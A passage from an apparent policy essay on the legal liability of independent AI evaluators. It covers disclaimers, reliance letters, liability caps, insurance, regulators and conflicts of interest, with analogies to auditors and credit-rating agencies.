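A disclaimer can defeat most claims for financial loss if the reader sees it before relying on the report. Under the known-user rule, it also helps show who the intended users were. A sentence such as "This report is for the shop's directors only" would make the insurer's claim much harder to win. It would protect the evaluator less if the evaluator had then sent the insurer a copy and answered questions about the premium.

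Under UK law, a business cannot use a disclaimer to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses only where this is reasonable. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed the danger of an unsupported chimney. The House of Lords held that the surveyor could not rely on a disclaimer against the buyer, who had paid for the valuation and had little choice but to trust it. A court would be less sympathetic to an insurer with its own analysts. A disclaimer in a report would probably not bind the courier, who never saw it.

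A reliance letter has the opposite effect. The evaluator signs a letter to a named outsider, agreeing that it may rely on the report for a stated purpose, usually up to a stated amount. This gives the insurer a claim under every rule in the table. The evaluator, in turn, learns how much it could owe and can charge for the risk. The insurer's letter should specify:

- the version of the agent and the tests it covers;
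- the policy or policies the insurer may price with it;
- the date after which the insurer may no longer rely on it;
- the maximum the evaluator will pay;
- whether the evaluator must report errors it discovers later.

Liability can also depend on when the accountant learned of the outsider's reliance. New Jersey's statute requires the accountant to have known of it at the time of the engagement, or to have agreed to it with the client later. The state's Supreme Court rejected an argument that learning of it during the audit was enough, according to Gibbons Law Alert. The statute covers only accountants, but an insurer would be wise to get its letter signed before an AI evaluator starts testing.

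Accounting firms also use a letter in which a reader agrees, in return for seeing the report, not to rely on it. A similar letter would let an insurer study an evaluator's methods without gaining a claim against the evaluator. But the insurer should not then base its premium on the results unless it has checked them itself.

### The arguments for and against a wider duty

The best argument for a wider duty is that evaluators control the quality of their work, and outsiders generally can't check it. The California court expected lenders and investors to protect themselves by examining a company's accounts or commissioning their own audit. An insurer can arrange its own test of a refund agent, but it can't rerun a biological test on an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. The court also reasoned that an auditor's fault is usually secondary because clients prepare their own accounts.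 That reasoning doesn't apply to an evaluator that writes the questions, runs the test and scores the answers.

Some evaluation results are also much closer to a weight of beans than to an audit opinion. If an agent failed 9 of 300 requests, someone can recount the failures from the logs, but careful experts may disagree about whether the agent is safe enough to use. Evaluators should find it much easier to accept liability for the count than for the judgement about safety.

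However, the losses can be far larger than the fee. If the insurer uses one $20,000 test to price policies for 200 shops with the same agent, its total loss is $17.5 million, or 875 times the fee. An evaluator that didn't know about the other 199 shops could not charge for that risk or test more carefully. After a catastrophe, the claims would exceed the assets of any evaluation company, so a duty would compensate few of the victims.

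Evaluators might also stop publishing. If METR had owed a duty of care to every insurer and investor who read its unpaid report on OpenAI's agents, its lawyers would probably have advised it to publish less. Stark points out that accounting was still a young profession when Cardozo protected it, and AI evaluation is now much younger. But protecting accountants left careful lenders such as Ultramares to bear the losses.

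Credit-rating agencies provide some evidence that this fear is realistic. In 2010, Congress removed an exemption that had protected them from liability as experts under securities law. The main agencies had more money and lawyers than any AI testing laboratory, but they still refused to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements. New sales of some asset-backed securities stalled, and within days the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the rule that required the ratings.

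The objection that testing methods are unsettled is weaker. It is a good reason not to penalise an evaluator for choosing one respectable test over another, but it doesn't excuse a scoring program that marks wrong answers as right. Courts could deal with most of this problem by asking whether the evaluator followed the method it described and disclosed the method's important limits.

These arguments support a duty to people the evaluator has agreed to inform, but not to every foreseeable reader. The duty should not depend on payment, since a free report can mislead a named insurer as badly as a paid one. A researcher who publishes a preprint should owe readers honesty, and a correction if the preprint turns out to be wrong. If a developer later cites the preprint in a system card, the developer should be responsible for that use.

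### Named users, caps, insurance and regulators

A duty limited to named users works well for insurers and large customers, which can refuse to deal without a reliance letter. Its main weakness is that a developer can ask the evaluator to name only the developer. A law that requires an audit could prevent this by naming at least one other user, such as the state agency that receives the report. Such a law would not help the shopper with the $500 coat, but a lawsuit against an evaluator is a poor remedy for such a small loss.

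A cap makes the largest claims manageable. The $20,000 limit in the earlier example is too low, because the evaluator would lose only its fee even if its carelessness cost the insurer $87,500. A $250,000 cap would cover that loss. If the insurer had used the report for all 200 shops, the same cap would leave only $1,250 for each, so the evaluator and insurer should agree on the number of policies when they set the cap. Germany caps what careless auditors owe for a statutory audit, with higher limits for listed companies. A cap for AI evaluators should not apply to fraud or personal injury.

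An evaluator would then need insurance. Suppose it writes 50 reports a year, and one leads to a valid claim for the full $250,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per report, or $6,250 if a fifth of the premium goes to the insurer's costs and profit. The evaluator could cover this by raising its fee from $20,000 to $26,250, which would be affordable for most commercial work. But the 2% claim rate is an assumption, and no insurer yet has enough claims against AI evaluators to estimate it well. A scoring error could also affect all 50 reports at once, so the insurer would probably set a yearly limit. A non-profit that charges nothing would need a grant to pay the premium, or could publish its work without naming any users.

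Enforcement by regulators alone would avoid large private claims and let the state act when no single person has lost enough to sue. California's register of auditors mostly takes this approach, as do the states that protect actuaries from outsiders' claims. But a regulator that removes a careless evaluator from a register does not repay the insurer. It may also act slowly or impose a small penalty. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that accountants for FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

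The most workable arrangement combines these options. Evaluators would owe a duty to named users, with liability capped at an amount their insurance covers, and regulators would protect everyone else. People with physical injuries would keep their ordinary negligence claims. Their case is particularly strong when a developer uses the evaluator's report as a defense against them, as SB 813 may allow in California.

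### Independence

A duty of care does little to make evaluators independent. If an evaluator owns shares in the shop but correctly reports all nine failures, the insurer has lost nothing and so cannot claim damages. Bias also often affects choices that a court would hesitate to call careless, such as picking slightly easier questions or softening a conclusion. Rules on payment and appointment can address conflicts of interest before anyone suffers a loss.

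According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It also required lead audit partners to rotate and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Investors could already sue Andersen for false reports, but that had not stopped it from taking the consulting work.

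The credit-rating agencies had a simpler conflict of interest. Before 2008, banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked an agency's view could go to a more lenient competitor. Scholl stresses that the government had certified these agencies, and that their penalties came only years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that had insisted on accurate ratings would have lost business immediately.

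Sometimes a lack of independence also leads to an inaccurate report that supports a legal claim. In 2014, an Australian appeals court held Standard & Poor's liable to local councils that had bought notes with its highest rating and lost most of their money. The agency had not properly checked a key figure it accepted from the bank that created the notes. The councils recovered damages because the rating was careless and they had relied on it, regardless of the agency's motives.

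Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, nevertheless wants AI verifiers to compete. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the government should set the safety outcomes and license independent organisations to test for them. According to Scholl, Freedman expects this to keep technical findings separate from politics, and competition is meant to encourage each verifier to improve the science of measuring AI safety. These are advantages over a single government laboratory, which could be slow to adopt new methods and vulnerable to political pressure.

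Scholl replies that developers would choose verifiers that are fast, cheap and no stricter than the licence requires. Some customers might prefer a lenient verifier too, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. He is right about what happens when developers choose, but he goes too far in suggesting that random assignment would destroy the incentive to innovate. The state could give more assignments to verifiers whose earlier findings had held up, or that had found faults others missed. Verifiers would then compete to impress the state, which has its own biases but does not sell the model.

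Koivula and Tlaie instead propose paying assessors from a common fund, to which AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose the assessors, require them to rotate after a set period, and provide a protected way to report interference. A $10 million contribution could pay for ten audits at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, if each costs the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as a minimum.

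The fund would make it much harder for a developer to punish an honest assessor by hiring someone else the next year. But contributions would be voluntary, so companies could still threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the findings. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund, although the Forum's members are the companies under assessment. They propose that an independent non-profit administer it, with input from industry and civil society. For the fund to be independent, its board should have the final say over appointments, and the law should require both the contributions and access to the models.
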